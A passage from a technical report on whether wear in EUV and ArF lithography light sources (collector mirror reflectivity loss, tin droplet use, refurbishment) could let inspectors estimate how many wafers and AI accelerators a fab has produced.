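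Water vapour can oxidise the coating, as it can on the scanner's mirrors. Van Kampen notes that engineers cannot bake a lithography machine to dry it out, so some water always remains. A thin cap, often of ruthenium, protects the silicon below. Hydrogen can also enter the coating and build up until blisters form, depending on the cap. Panici and Ruzic describe an experiment in which hydrogen plasma blistered a mirror capped with silicon nitride but did not harm one capped with zirconium nitride.

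Heat causes a slower change, in which molybdenum and silicon diffuse into each other and blur the boundaries that reflect the light. Manufacturers cool the collector to prevent this. Feigl and colleagues describe a coating with extra barrier layers that withstands 600°C. A collector with this coating reflected about 58 percent of the light, compared with over 66 percent for an earlier one without it. How far the layers mix depends on how hot the mirror was and for how long, so they could mix by different amounts in two mirrors that received the same number of pulses.

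Hydrogen can remove tin deposits and reverse oxidation of the capping layer, but eroded, blistered or mixed layers and implanted tin require a new coating.

### Published rates of loss

ASML reported a reflectivity loss of 0.6 percent per billion pulses in 2016 and 0.4 percent in 2017. Fomenkov and colleagues plot reflectivity against pulses for both collectors and label both as coming from the NXE:3300 scanner. Fomenkov's later slides instead assign the 0.4 percent to its successor, the NXE:3350B, at 125 watts, and give 0.15 percent for the NXE:3400B at 250 watts. In *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a summary of an ASML conference talk, Chen reports that by 2021 collectors lost 10 percent over 200 billion pulses, or 0.05 percent per billion. Panici and Ruzic cite a similar ASML figure of 0.04 percent.

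Gigaphoton's reported reflectivity losses fell in a similar way a little later. In *High-power LPP-EUV source with long collector mirror lifetime* (2017), Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues reported a loss of 0.5 percent for a test mirror and 0.4 percent for a real collector, both above 100 watts. In *Challenge of high power LPP-EUV source with long collector mirror lifetime* (2019), the company reported less than 0.4 percent over 30 billion pulses at about 125 watts. *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022) gives less than 0.15 percent at about the same power.

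The newest figure comes from an abstract in EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), which describes a Gigaphoton source for inspecting masks. The source's collector lost 11 percent of its reflectivity in a 5,500-hour test at 20,000 pulses a second. If the source fired throughout, it produced about 396 billion pulses, and the collector lost about 0.028 percent per billion. A scanner's source fires at least twice as often, so this rate may not apply to it.

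No degradation rate appears to be public for the sources that fabs now install, which are much more powerful than the 250-watt machines of 2021. Trumpf, which makes the infrared lasers, says in another of the 2026 abstracts that production sources run at up to 600 watts, and ASML says in *Our business strategy* that the latest ones fire 60,000 times a second. ASML also changed the parts that matter most for wear. In *EUV Industrialization*, Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023) describe a new tin management system for the NXE:3800E scanner and a more reflective collector.

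Source power is set to increase further. Van de Kerkhof (2025), who works at ASML, reports that the company reached 1,000 watts in 2025 and warns that such power creates difficulties for materials and cleaning. Heise's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML expects to have the technology ready for mass production by 2030. Trumpf says the 1,000-watt source will fire 100,000 times a second.

The rate of damage in ASML's sources fell as their power rose. Panici and Ruzic attribute this to the extra light, which splits more hydrogen into the reactive atoms that remove tin. But ASML was also redesigning its sources and improving their protection, so the older figures do not show whether greater power alone will speed up the damage or slow it down. To estimate how long a collector would last at 500 watts, Panici and Ruzic assume a loss of 0.08 percent per billion pulses, twice the lowest ASML rate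 they cite.

### What a 10 percent loss implies

If a collector has lost a share *L* of its reflectivity at a constant rate *r* per billion pulses, it has received

*N* = *L* / *r*

billion pulses. The table applies this to a loss of 10 percent.

| Reported | Source | EUV power | Loss per billion pulses | Pulses implied by a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ASML NXE:3300B | 80 W | 0.6% | 17 billion |
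| 2017 | Gigaphoton, test mirror | Over 100 W | 0.5% | 20 billion |
| 2017 | Gigaphoton, real collector | Over 100 W | 0.4% | 25 billion |
| 2017 | ASML NXE:3350B | 125 W | 0.4% | 25 billion |
| 2019 | ASML NXE:3400B | 250 W | 0.15% | 67 billion |
| 2021 | ASML sources in fabs | 250 W | 0.05% | 200 billion |
| 2022 | Gigaphoton, real collector | About 125 W | Under 0.15% | Over 67 billion |
| 2026 | Gigaphoton, mask inspection | Not stated | 0.028% | About 360 billion |

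At 50,000 pulses a second, the same 10 percent loss could mean four days of continuous running at the 2016 rate or 46 days at the 2021 rate. Knowing the power would not be enough to determine the running time, because the two ASML figures for 250 watts differ by a factor of three. Knowing the scanner model would not be enough either, if Fomenkov and colleagues are right that both of their curves come from the NXE:3300.

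Inspectors would also have to know whether a reported loss is in percentage points or is a percentage of the mirror's initial reflectivity. Panici and Ruzic explain that ASML uses the second measure. A mirror that starts at 41 percent reflectivity and drops by 10 percentage points has lost 24 percent of its initial reflectivity, so confusing the two measures would change the estimated pulse count by a factor of 2.4.

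Slower wear also makes it harder to estimate the pulse count of a recent collector. After 40 billion pulses, or about nine days of continuous running, a mirror that loses 0.05 percent of its reflectivity per billion pulses has lost only 2 percent. An error of half a percentage point in measuring that loss would make the pulse count uncertain by a quarter. Fomenkov shows images of collectors formed by the EUV light they reflect, so inspectors might be able to map the damage without opening the vessel. A map could also help them recognise drips and exclude those areas from the measurement.

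Even a correct pulse count would not give the amount of light directly, because the energy per pulse varies. A 250-watt source firing 50,000 times a second delivers 5 millijoules per pulse, while a 600-watt source firing 60,000 times a second delivers 10. A dirty collector mirror reduces the light delivered per pulse. When the mirror has lost 10 percent of its reflectivity, the scanner needs about 11 percent more pulses to deliver the same resist dose, unless the source makes each pulse stronger.

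### Cleaning with hydrogen and other methods

As in the scanner, hydrogen cleans the mirror during operation. Heat and radiation from the plasma split hydrogen molecules into single atoms, and four of these can combine with a tin atom to form stannane, SnH₄, a gas that the pumps remove. But stannane breaks up easily, especially on surfaces already covered with tin, and then leaves its tin behind. Fomenkov and colleagues express the balance as

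net cleaning rate = rate of stannane formation × (1 − share of tin redeposited)

The tin left on the mirror is the difference between what arrives and what hydrogen removes, so small changes in cleaning have large effects on the deposit. If hydrogen removes 95 percent of the arriving tin in one source and 97 percent in another, tin builds up at 5 percent of the arrival rate in the first and 3 percent in the second. For the same deposit, the second source has fired about 1.7 times as many pulses. If hydrogen removed tin as fast as it arrived, the deposit would stop growing and could not be used to estimate the number of later pulses.

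Researchers have tried to make the cleaning faster. In one experiment that Panici and Ruzic review, hydrogen atoms from a hot tungsten filament removed a tin film 10 nanometres thick at 28 nanometres a minute at first, but at only 0.3 nanometres a minute as the film grew thin, probably because stannane was redepositing tin. Hydrogen works better when ions strike the surface at the same time. Removing a single atom of tin took about 90,000 hydrogen atoms in one test without ions and 2,500 in another with them.

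Hydrogen plasma, which supplies both atoms and ions, restored the reflectivity of small mirror samples that researchers had coated with tin. University of Illinois researchers also tried a plasma source on a deliberately contaminated collector at ASML's San Diego site. It removed 1 to 1.5 nanometres of tin a minute from samples on the mirror 9 centimetres from the antenna, but the plasma was too small to cover the whole collector. ASML has also worked on cleaning inside the machine, which Fomenkov and colleagues expected to lengthen collector life in the NXE:3350B.

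Thick drops of tin need a different treatment. Böwering and Meier (2018), in *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors*, used "tin pest", a change of crystal structure that makes cold tin expand and crumble. They dripped molten tin onto mirror samples in a vacuum chamber, sprinkled on seed particles of the brittle form, and cooled the samples to between −25°C and −40°C. The drops cracked within hours, and puffs of dry gas blew them off. On one badly contaminated sample, the area covered by tin fell from 16.3 percent to 0.94 percent. Another mirror, measured before and after the process, lost only 0.5 percent of its reflectivity, with an upper limit of 1 percent.

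This result is useful to fabs but a problem for inspectors, because if the method works as well on a full-size collector, a mirror that had lost a sixth of its reflectivity to tin could look almost new the next day. Other methods take longer. Hydrochloric acid dissolves tin, but technicians usually have to take the collector module apart, which puts it out of use for several weeks. Jets of carbon dioxide snow remove rough, powdery tin but are less effective on smooth, thick deposits.

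### Refurbishment and recoating

When cleaning is not enough, a company such as optiX fab can repair the coating. Feigl and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. The first keeps most of the original layers, repairs the damaged top and adds a new cap, which brings the mirror back to about 90 percent of its initial reflectivity. The second replaces the whole coating without losing any reflectivity. In their example, a mirror's average reflectivity was 39.8 percent with its initial coating and 43.8 percent with the replacement.

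Both methods would mislead an inspector who did not know about them. A mirror repaired the first way has already lost 10 percent of its reflectivity when it returns to service. An inspector using the 2021 rate would attribute that loss to 200 billion pulses, even if the mirror had received none since the repair. A mirror repaired the second way would look new regardless of its age.

### What might survive in a used collector

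The work of Feigl and colleagues is the closest thing to a published examination of used collectors. They found tin, ion damage, oxidation and blistering, all confined to the top of the coating. They also mapped reflectivity at the end of a collector's life and after each of five refurbishment steps. They did not relate the damage to pulse counts. No depth profile of a used production collector appears to be public.

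Implanted tin is the most plausible lasting trace, because hydrogen reacts only with tin it can reach. An examiner could look for it with secondary-ion mass spectrometry, which wears away the surface with an ion beam and identifies the atoms that come out. Panici and Ruzic describe such measurements on mirror samples before and after exposure to hydrogen plasma. The plasma did not erode the cap or implant hydrogen. The layers appeared slightly mixed, but the researchers attributed this to the instrument's beam, so the method might make small amounts of real mixing in a used collector hard to detect.

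The number of pulses could not be worked out from implanted tin alone. Measurements by Fomenkov and colleagues show that higher hydrogen pressure reduces both the number of fast ions that reach the mirror and their energy. The amount of implanted tin would therefore depend on how well the gas had protected the mirror as well as on the number of pulses. It would probably also level off, because ions that sputter the surface remove tin implanted earlier. Tin ions with a few thousand electronvolts stop within nanometres of the surface, so a refurbisher who replaced the top layers would remove most of them.

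Thinning of the mirror's coating could provide another record. Reflectivity hardly changes as layer pairs are added beyond about 50, and Feigl and colleagues show an early collector with 60. Such a mirror could lose a few pairs with little effect on its performance, and an examiner could count the remaining pairs in a cross-section under an electron microscope. But the count would be a useful record only if sputtering removed layers at a steady rate, and the hydrogen is there to prevent sputtering.

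Isotope ratios, the basis of the graphite method, cannot be used to estimate a collector's past use. Neutrons can change atomic nuclei, but EUV photons and tin ions have far too little energy, so the isotopes of the molybdenum, silicon and tin stay the same even after a trillion pulses.

Better data may come from ANGEL, a US project in which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the developer of the graphite method, is studying how tin and hydrogen damage EUV mirrors. The researchers plan to use experiments and models to link plasma conditions to changes in the mirror. They aim to make mirrors last longer, but an examiner would need the same relationship to infer exposure from damage.

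### How the collector compares with graphite

Of the six requirements for a good production record, the collector best meets the requirement for a known starting state. Feigl and colleagues show reflectivity measurements at 3,360 points on one newly coated mirror. With such a map, inspectors would know that mirror's original condition, which they can't expect to know for most scanner lenses.

The collector is a poor long-term record because fabs replace it. Panici and Ruzic write that fabs typically replaced collectors after 100 billion pulses, and that the industry was just beginning to reach its target of 1 trillion. Over the 5.4 trillion pulses that a scanner's projection mirrors might receive, a source would use 54 collectors at the shorter life or five to six at the longer one. A collector inspected at a random moment would, on average, have been exposed to about 1 percent of those pulses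 at the shorter life and 9 percent at the longer one. Replacement has also become faster. It took 120 hours on the NXE:3300B, but ASML designed the NXE:3400C so that it would take less than eight.

The reflectivity lost per pulse varies, as the table of rates shows, and cleaning can reverse the loss. Drips, water and heat can also cause losses largely unrelated to the number of pulses. As with the discharge chamber, inspectors would also need resist doses and the number of passes per wafer to calculate chip production. A collector examined alone could therefore support only a very rough estimate, probably no better than a factor of several unless the manufacturer supplied the wear rate for that source and period.

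As with discharge chambers, counting the collectors a source has used may be more informative than examining one. Böwering and Meier describe collector modules as expensive parts that manufacturers design for exchange, refurbishment and reuse. Each exchange can leave a delivery record and each refurbishment can produce measurements, often at a company the fab doesn't control. If a fab declared 500 billion pulses but its suppliers had records of ten collectors, each of which usually lasts 100 billion pulses, either the collectors had failed early or the fab had run the source twice as much as it declared.

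## Tin droplets and the EUV source's other worn parts

The tin that dirties the collector comes from the droplet generator, a replaceable unit that uses about 0.3 kilograms of tin a day. Each pulse of EUV light needs one droplet, so the weight of tin used sets an upper limit on the number of pulses, if inspectors know about all the tin. The generator probably keeps running while the scanner changes wafers or stands idle, though, so tin use mostly measures how many hours the source was on.

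### How the generator makes droplets

Fomenkov's 2019 slides show how ASML's droplet generator works. It melts tin in a small vessel, and pressurised gas pushes the liquid through a filter and out of a fine nozzle. A thin jet breaks up by itself into drops of uneven size, so the generator vibrates the jet to make it break at regular intervals. Groups of small droplets then merge in flight into larger ones with wide gaps between them. The finished droplets were 27 micrometres across and moved at 80 metres a second. At 50,000 droplets a second, they were 1.6 millimetres apart.

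The gaps between droplets protect each one from the plasma made from the one before. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) shows a stream of 120,000 droplets a second in which the plasma visibly distorted the next droplet, half a millimetre behind. More pulses per second therefore require faster droplets, which need higher pressure. *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (Fomenkov, 2016) gives speeds of 26 metres a second at 3.5 megapascals and 121 metres a second at 55 megapascals (about 550 times atmospheric pressure).

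The laser hits each droplet twice. A weak pre-pulse flattens it into a disc about 400 micrometres wide, and a main pulse of the same width turns the disc into plasma. Without the pre-pulse, most of the main beam would miss the droplet. The share of laser energy that became useful EUV light rose from 0.8 percent in ASML's early sources to 5.5 percent in its 2016 development source, largely because of the pre-pulse. This is one reason the light per pulse differs so much between sources.

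### How long a generator lasts

In 2012, a droplet generator held enough tin for about a week, according to Farrar and colleagues. Changing generators and collectors caused most of the source's downtime. In one test, a generator ran for 46 days without its droplets becoming unstable.

In 2015, Gigaphoton reported a droplet generator life of 300 hours in a poster by Abe, Kawasuji and colleagues, *Key components technology update of 100W EUV light source for HVM*. By 2016, ASML's best generators had run for more than 1,000 hours in its own laboratory and more than 350 hours in a fab, and both were still working.

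When droplet generators ran out of tin about once a week, counting the empty ones would have given a rough total of operating hours. Refilling has since made this harder. A TSMC patent, *Refill and replacement method for droplet generator* (Tu, Chang and colleagues, 2021), describes halting the laser and cooling the generator before adding tin. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019*, however, reports that fabs can refill the generator in ASML's NXE:3400C without shutting down the source.

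ASML has continued to change the generator. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (2024) lists an improved generator among the reasons the NXE:3800E's source exceeds 500 watts. An ASML spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* that the 1,000-watt source will need a faster generator, which is still years from sale.

### Droplets that the laser misses

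An EUV source, like an excimer laser, stops emitting light between fields and while the scanner changes wafers. In the Cymer patent *EUV light source with subsystem(s) for maintaining LPP drive laser output*, Partlo, Sandstrom and colleagues (2014) describe a typical burst of 20,000 pulses lasting half a second.

In their design, the droplets and laser pulses continue during these pauses. A sensor detects each droplet a few millimetres before it reaches the laser's focus, and a circuit times the laser pulse to hit it. When the scanner signals the end of a burst, the circuit adds a delay of about half the time between droplets, so the pulses pass between them. This avoids the difficulty of stopping and restarting the generator and keeps the laser's mirrors at a steady temperature.

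The source has a catcher for unused droplets, and ASML reports generator life in hours and collector life in pulses. Both facts fit with droplets flowing between exposures, though a patent does not prove that the machines in fabs work this way.

ASML's 2016 figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of droplets the laser hit. Collectors on NXE:3300 sources in fabs lasted about three months, or 80 billion pulses. A generator running nonstop at 50,000 droplets a second would have produced about 390 billion in that time, so the laser would have hit about a fifth of them. If the generator ran 80 percent of the time, roughly the best machines' availability, the share rises to about a quarter. These machines were not yet in volume production, and the share is probably higher in a busy fab today.

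Some older designs use even fewer of their droplets. *Sn droplet target development for laser produced plasma EUV light source* (Nakano, Yabu and colleagues, 2008) describes making up to 500,000 droplets a second, charging selected ones, and steering those out of the stream for the laser to hit. UCFRF's *Droplet Target Delivery Method for High Pulse Rate Laser Plasma Extreme Ultraviolet* (2007) puts spare droplets between the targets to shield each target from the previous plasma. In such a source, a pulse count estimated from tin use would be far too high even if the scanner never paused.

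The controller's log would be much more useful than the tin. In the Cymer design, the scanner sends a start and a stop command for every burst, so a log of these commands would distinguish exposures from idle running.

### From kilograms to droplets

A spherical droplet of diameter *d* has a mass of

*m* = π*d*³ρ / 6

where ρ is the density of liquid tin, about 7 grams per cubic centimetre. A 27-micrometre droplet has a mass of about 72 nanograms. The table applies the formula to three published droplet sizes, with the same rate for each so that only the size differs.

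| Reported | Developer | Diameter | Mass | Droplets per kilogram | Tin per day at 50,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Cymer | 30 µm | 99 ng | 10 billion | 0.43 kg |
| 2015 | Gigaphoton | 20 µm | 29 ng | 34 billion | 0.13 kg |
| 2019 | ASML | 27 µm | 72 ng | 14 billion | 0.31 kg |

The mass is proportional to the cube of the diameter, so a 3 percent error in *d* causes an error of about 9 percent in *m*. For a 27-micrometre droplet, 3 percent is less than a micrometre.

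Inspectors would also need to know the droplet rate, because tin flow depends mostly on the nozzle and the pressure. In one set of ASML tests, the same 5.5-micrometre nozzle at nearly the same pressure produced either 30,000 droplets of 37 micrometres or 50,000 droplets of 31 micrometres every second. The second setting made 70 percent more droplets from each kilogram of tin, but the tin flow differed by only about 2 percent.

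Still, a source cannot produce more EUV pulses than the number of droplets it uses. If inspectors could establish that a source had used 100 kilograms of tin in its life, all in 27-micrometre droplets, they would know it had produced at most about 1.4 trillion EUV pulses. That limit would help them work out the most a fab could have made. It would be less useful for challenging a low declaration, because the fab could say the source had spent most of its time idling.

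### Where the tin goes

Richardson, Takenoshita and Schmid, in *Tin inventory for HVM EUVL sources*, an early comparison of possible EUV sources, divide the tin supplied into three parts:

tin supplied = tin that produces EUV light + tin retrieved + tin wasted

For a source that fires at pure tin droplets, they assumed 52-micrometre droplets and that half the tin in each could be retrieved after the laser hit it. Even so, about 52 kilograms of tin a year would spread through the vessel, while less than half a kilogram would produce the useful light. Modern droplets have about an eighth of that mass, so these totals do not apply to ASML's machines, but far more tin still spreads through the vessel than produces useful light.

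Droplets that the laser misses fly into the catcher. The rest of the tin ends up on the vessel's walls, the vanes that collect debris, or the collector, or leaves in the exhaust as stannane gas. Inspectors could therefore estimate the number of pulses by subtracting the mass of tin in the catcher from the mass supplied and dividing by the mass of one droplet.

If a source uses 311 grams of tin in a day and the laser hits a fifth of the droplets, the catcher holds 249 grams, and the remaining 62 grams correspond to about 860 million pulses. If both weights are accurate to 1 percent, their difference is uncertain by about 4 grams, or 6 percent. Combining this with the 9 percent error in droplet mass gives √(6² + 9²), or about 11 percent, slightly better than the estimate for a discharge chamber.

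This calculation assumes that no tin from droplets the laser hit reaches the catcher. If half of it did, the estimate would be half the true number of pulses. Inspectors could measure this share by running the source for a known number of pulses. A greater difficulty is that technicians have to empty the catcher, so weighing its contents would show only what the source had done since it was last emptied. For earlier years, inspectors would need the old tin or records of its disposal. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring future production than to reconstructing past production.

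Recycling could also make the upper limit too low. Engineers have patented systems that collect tin from the vanes and the catcher, filter it, and return it to use. A fab with such a system would buy less tin than its generators used, so a limit based on purchases could fall below the true number of pulses. Richardson and colleagues thought tin was too cheap to be worth recycling for its value alone, but they expected that sources using a lot of it would need recycling anyway. Tin's low price also gives fabs little reason to keep careful records of it.

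### Nozzles, vessel deposits and the drive laser

Flowing tin might enlarge the nozzle, but the amount of enlargement would depend on how much tin had passed through, so it would also measure operating hours. Nozzles may not last long enough to wear much. Gigaphoton credited its 300-hour generator life to better particle control, which suggests that blockages were the main limit.

Deposits in the vessel should follow the number of pulses more closely, because they come from droplets that the laser has hit. But the amount per pulse varies widely. Yamazaki, Mizoguchi and colleagues (2014), in *Key components technology update of 100W HVM EUV source*, measured tin at the centre of a Gigaphoton collector. With 25-micrometre droplets, it built up by 0.5 nanometres per million pulses. With 20-micrometre droplets, which contain about half as much tin, the rate was below 0.002 nanometres per million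 pulses, at least 250 times lower. Fabs can also remove deposits by cleaning the vessel, and according to Heise, ASML now builds it in modules partly for that purpose.

The drive laser, which supplies the infrared pulses, has a small seed laser and a chain of carbon dioxide amplifiers. Dozens of mirrors may guide the beam through the amplifiers, and every pulse heats these mirrors. In the Cymer design, the laser fires at the same rate whether or not the scanner needs light, so wear on the mirrors and amplifiers would again measure operating hours rather than exposures. The number of laser pulses per droplet has also changed, from one in the earliest sources to two now and three in the 1,000-watt design.

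### EUV sources without a droplet stream

Some EUV sources make plasma with an electric discharge. In one type, a laser vaporises a little tin from an electrode, and a high-voltage current through the vapour turns it into plasma. Tin leaves the electrode only when the source fires, so the amount lost should depend on the number of pulses rather than time.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that each pulse in such a source removes about 950 nanograms of tin, of which the electrodes recapture about 30 percent. They estimate that roughly a kilogram is wasted each week, but caution that the mass of tin such sources need can vary by many orders of magnitude. Inspectors would therefore have to calibrate for each design separately. The electrodes might wear as they do in an excimer laser, although a coating of liquid tin can protect the metal and re-form between pulses.

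Particle accelerators could produce EUV light without tin. In a free-electron laser, a beam of fast electrons passes through a row of magnets with alternating poles, which make it wiggle and emit light. Storage rings, which keep the same electrons circulating, could produce EUV light in a similar way. Neither machine has droplets, a catcher or a collector facing a plasma, so neither would leave the traces described above.

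An accelerator would leave other traces, because high-energy electrons make some of the materials they strike radioactive and radiation can weaken permanent magnets. The radioactivity would come from changes in atomic nuclei, as in the graphite method, but it fades as the isotopes decay. It would also depend on how many electrons strayed from the beam or hit the beam dump, the block that absorbs them. One accelerator could supply several scanners, so even a perfect record of its use would not show how much each scanner had printed.

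### China's EUV sources

China has a prototype EUV machine but is not known to have made chips with it. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relays a Reuters report that engineers in Shenzhen completed the machine in early 2025, and that by December it could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. Potkin still described it as years from production in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026). Later headlines are consistent with this, including James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), which refers to "an EUV prototype with no chips", and Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026).

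Chinese groups are working on at least two types of light source. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that mass production is three to five years away. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the company's product page lists a source with a 1,000-watt drive laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation, but could not confirm that this was the model on display. ASML's strongest production source emits about 40 times as much EUV light.

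A team in Harbin is developing a discharge source instead. Pao, in Asia Times, cites Chinese media reports that its output is about 100 watts, and notes that some analysts doubt such sources can reach much higher power. An unconfirmed report on TechPowerUp described a discharge system under test at a Huawei site in Dongguan, with trial production due in the third quarter of 2025 and mass manufacturing in 2026. The later accounts of a prototype that had not produced chips suggest that this schedule, if it was real, slipped.

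For now, ArF scanners are the machines that matter for China's own production of AI chips, and China has begun to build these too. According to Potkin, the state-owned company Aishengna is leading production of immersion scanners, the type that prints the finest ArF layers. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

If Chinese EUV machines start making chips, they will need their own calibration, as Chinese excimer lasers would. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that the Shenzhen team used components salvaged from older ASML machines. These parts could mislead inspectors by showing wear from exposures made years earlier in another fab.

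## From pulses to wafers to AI accelerators

To get from an exact pulse count to a count of AI chips, inspectors would still have to work out how many pulses each wafer pass took, how many passes each finished wafer needed, and what share of the wafers carried accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. With access to the scanners and the fab's process documents, they could probably estimate the number of finished wafers to within 10 to 20 percent. The accelerators' share is much harder to find, because a light source wears the same way whichever chips it is used to print.

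### Pulses per pass with an excimer laser

The laser fires at a steady rate while the scanner sweeps a field, so the number of pulses in one wafer pass is

*p* = *F* × (*L* + *s*) / *v* × *f*

where *F* is the number of fields, *L* is the length of a field, *s* is the width of the slit of light, *v* is the speed of the wafer and *f* is the pulse rate. The slit width matters because each sweep starts when the front edge of the slit enters the field and ends when the back edge leaves it.

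Nikon's product page for the NSR-S635E, an ArF immersion scanner, lists 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres, a scan speed of 900 millimetres a second and a 120-watt laser. Rokitski and colleagues describe a 120-watt laser that fires 6,000 times a second, and Oldham and Schenker analysed a model scanner with a slit 5 millimetres wide. With these values, each field takes 0.042 seconds and 253 pulses, and exposing all 96 fields once takes about 24,000 pulses. A slit twice as wide would raise the total to about 27,500.

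At Nikon's rated speed of 275 wafers an hour, each wafer spends 13.1 seconds in the machine, and the laser fires for 4.1 of those seconds, or 31 percent of the time. This is slightly more than the quarter implied by Cymer's service intervals.

Dividing a laser's daily pulses by a scanner's daily wafers gives a second estimate of pulses per pass. Lasers in busy fabs fired about 130 million pulses a day in 2017. ASML gives 4,600 wafers a day as the record for its NXT:2000i scanner, and its *DUV lithography systems* says the latest machines can exceed 6,000. These outputs imply 28,000 and 22,000 pulses per pass. An average machine exposes fewer wafers, though, and at 3,500 a day the estimate would be 37,000. The two methods agree to within about 50 percent, which is reasonable for figures from different machines and years. The calculations below use 25,000, a round number for a modern scanner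 at full speed.

Inspectors inside a fab could measure the number of pulses per wafer much more accurately by running a wafer through the fab's own recipe and reading the laser's counter before and after. They would find it harder to learn which recipes the scanner had used in earlier years.

The number of pulses per wafer doesn't always change with the resist dose. At full speed, each point on the wafer lies under a 5-millimetre slit for 33 pulses, so a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre requires about 0.9 from each pulse. If a layer needs half the dose, the scanner can't move any faster, so it can use the same number of dimmer pulses. If a layer needs twice the dose and the pulses are already at full strength, the scanner has to move at half speed, which doubles the number of pulses.

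A scanner could also deliver a low dose by lowering the laser's pulse rate instead of its pulse energy. Rokitski and colleagues tested their laser at 1,500 to 6,000 pulses a second and 11.6 to 23 millijoules per pulse, and wrote that this range covers most cases in high-volume manufacturing. At the same scan speed, the lowest rate would use a quarter as many pulses per pass as the highest.

Fabs need enough pulses to expose a wafer evenly. Pulse energies vary at random, and averaging over more pulses makes the dose more even. *Lithographic scanning exposure projection apparatus*, a patent, explains that even identical pulses leave bands in the exposure where the edges of the slit fall, and describes an earlier design that reduced them with a high pulse rate. Steadier pulses need less averaging, and according to Tom's Hardware's *ArF laser light source to enable production of sub-45 nm semiconductors*,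 Cymer's XLR 500i had steadier pulses that could reduce the number a fab used on each wafer.

Newer machines may increase the number of pulses per wafer again. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* describes a scanner with a faster-firing laser, which makes the light more uniform. At the same scan speed, a laser that fired 10 percent faster would use 10 percent more pulses on every wafer.

The number of pulses per wafer also depends on field size, mainly on the field's width. If a fab's chips fit a field 20 millimetres wide instead of 26, the scanner needs 30 percent more sweeps to cover the wafer, and the laser fires 30 percent more pulses. Shortening the field from 33 to 25 millimetres adds only about 4 percent more pulses, because the scanner makes more sweeps but each one is shorter.

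### Pulses per pass with an EUV source

For EUV, the calculation starts from the light that the resist needs:

*p* = *H* × *A* / (*T* × *E*)

Here *H* is the resist dose, *A* is the exposed area, *T* is the share of the source's light that reaches the wafer, and *E* is the EUV energy per pulse. Van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* reports that the NXE:3800E exposes more than 220 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules per square centimetre, compared with 160 for the previous model. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* gives the maximum field size as the same as for ArF scanners. If the machine exposes 96 full fields at that dose, each pass needs 24.7 joules of light at the wafer. A 500-watt source firing 60,000 times a second produces 8.3 millijoules per pulse.

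ASML does not appear to publish *T*, but other figures put bounds on it. Ten mirrors that each reflect 70 percent of the light would transmit 2.8 percent of it. Real mirrors are no better, so a pass takes at least about 105,000 pulses. At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 16.4 seconds, and a source that never paused could fire at most 980,000 pulses in that time.

ASML's plans suggest a number in the upper part of this range. In a Reuters report carried by CGTN (2026), an ASML executive expects 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade, mainly from a source with about twice the power. That would save 5.5 seconds per wafer. If the whole saving came from halving the exposure time, exposure now takes 11 seconds, or about 650,000 pulses. If part of the saving came from faster wafer stages, the pulse count is lower.

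Data from older machines give a lower estimate of pulses per pass. Collectors in NXE:3300 sources lasted about three months, or 80 billion pulses. If each scanner exposed 1,000 wafers a day, each pass took about 890,000 pulses. Those 80-watt sources produced 1.6 millijoules per pulse, and ASML then rated its scanners at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre. Adjusting for today's stronger pulses and higher dose gives about 260,000 pulses per pass.

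Public data therefore support two plausible estimates that differ by a factor of 2.5. The calculations below use 400,000, which is near their geometric mean. As with ArF, inspectors could measure the current value by exposing one wafer and reading a counter.

In an EUV scanner, unlike an ArF scanner, the number of pulses per wafer should rise in proportion to the dose. CDRinfo's *ASML Demos NXE 3400B Production of 140 Wafers per Hour* (2018) describes a test at 20 millijoules per square centimetre, and a wafer at today's rated dose of 30 needs 50 percent more light. The test ran without a pellicle, a thin film that keeps dust off the mask. Light crosses the pellicle twice, going to and from the mask, so a pellicle that transmits 83 percent lets through only 69 percent after both crossings, and the source would have to fire 45 percent more pulses per wafer. A dirty collector also raises the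 number of pulses needed.

Higher source power does not by itself reduce the number of pulses per wafer. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) describes a 1,000-watt design that would deliver 10 millijoules per pulse, the same as today's 600-watt source. It would therefore use about as many pulses on each wafer but fire them faster.

### Exposures that make no product

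Some pulses, such as those a laser fires during calibration, never contribute to a finished chip. *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020), a product notice for Cymer's XLR 960ix, lists fewer automated calibrations as an improvement, so older lasers presumably fired more pulses for calibration.

Fabs also expose test wafers to check focus and alignment. If inspection after developing shows a misplaced pattern, the fab can strip the resist and expose the wafer again, which adds a pass without adding a wafer. Wafers that break or fail partway through their layers also use passes but produce no chips.

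Fabs rarely publish these losses. They are probably a few percent on a mature line, where scanner time is expensive, and much larger while engineers develop a new process. SMIC has been developing difficult processes on imported ArF scanners, so its early pulses may have produced few saleable wafers. An inspector who ignored these losses would overestimate production from the pulse count, which is the safer mistake when looking for an upper limit.

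### From passes to finished wafers

Fedasiuk and Torres write in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the US think tank AEI, that a seven-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, a fab must pattern each of the dozen or so most critical layers two or four times, which takes 24 to 48 passes on ArF immersion scanners. Some other layers also need immersion, while the coarser ones can run on older machines. Forty immersion passes per wafer seems a reasonable working figure.

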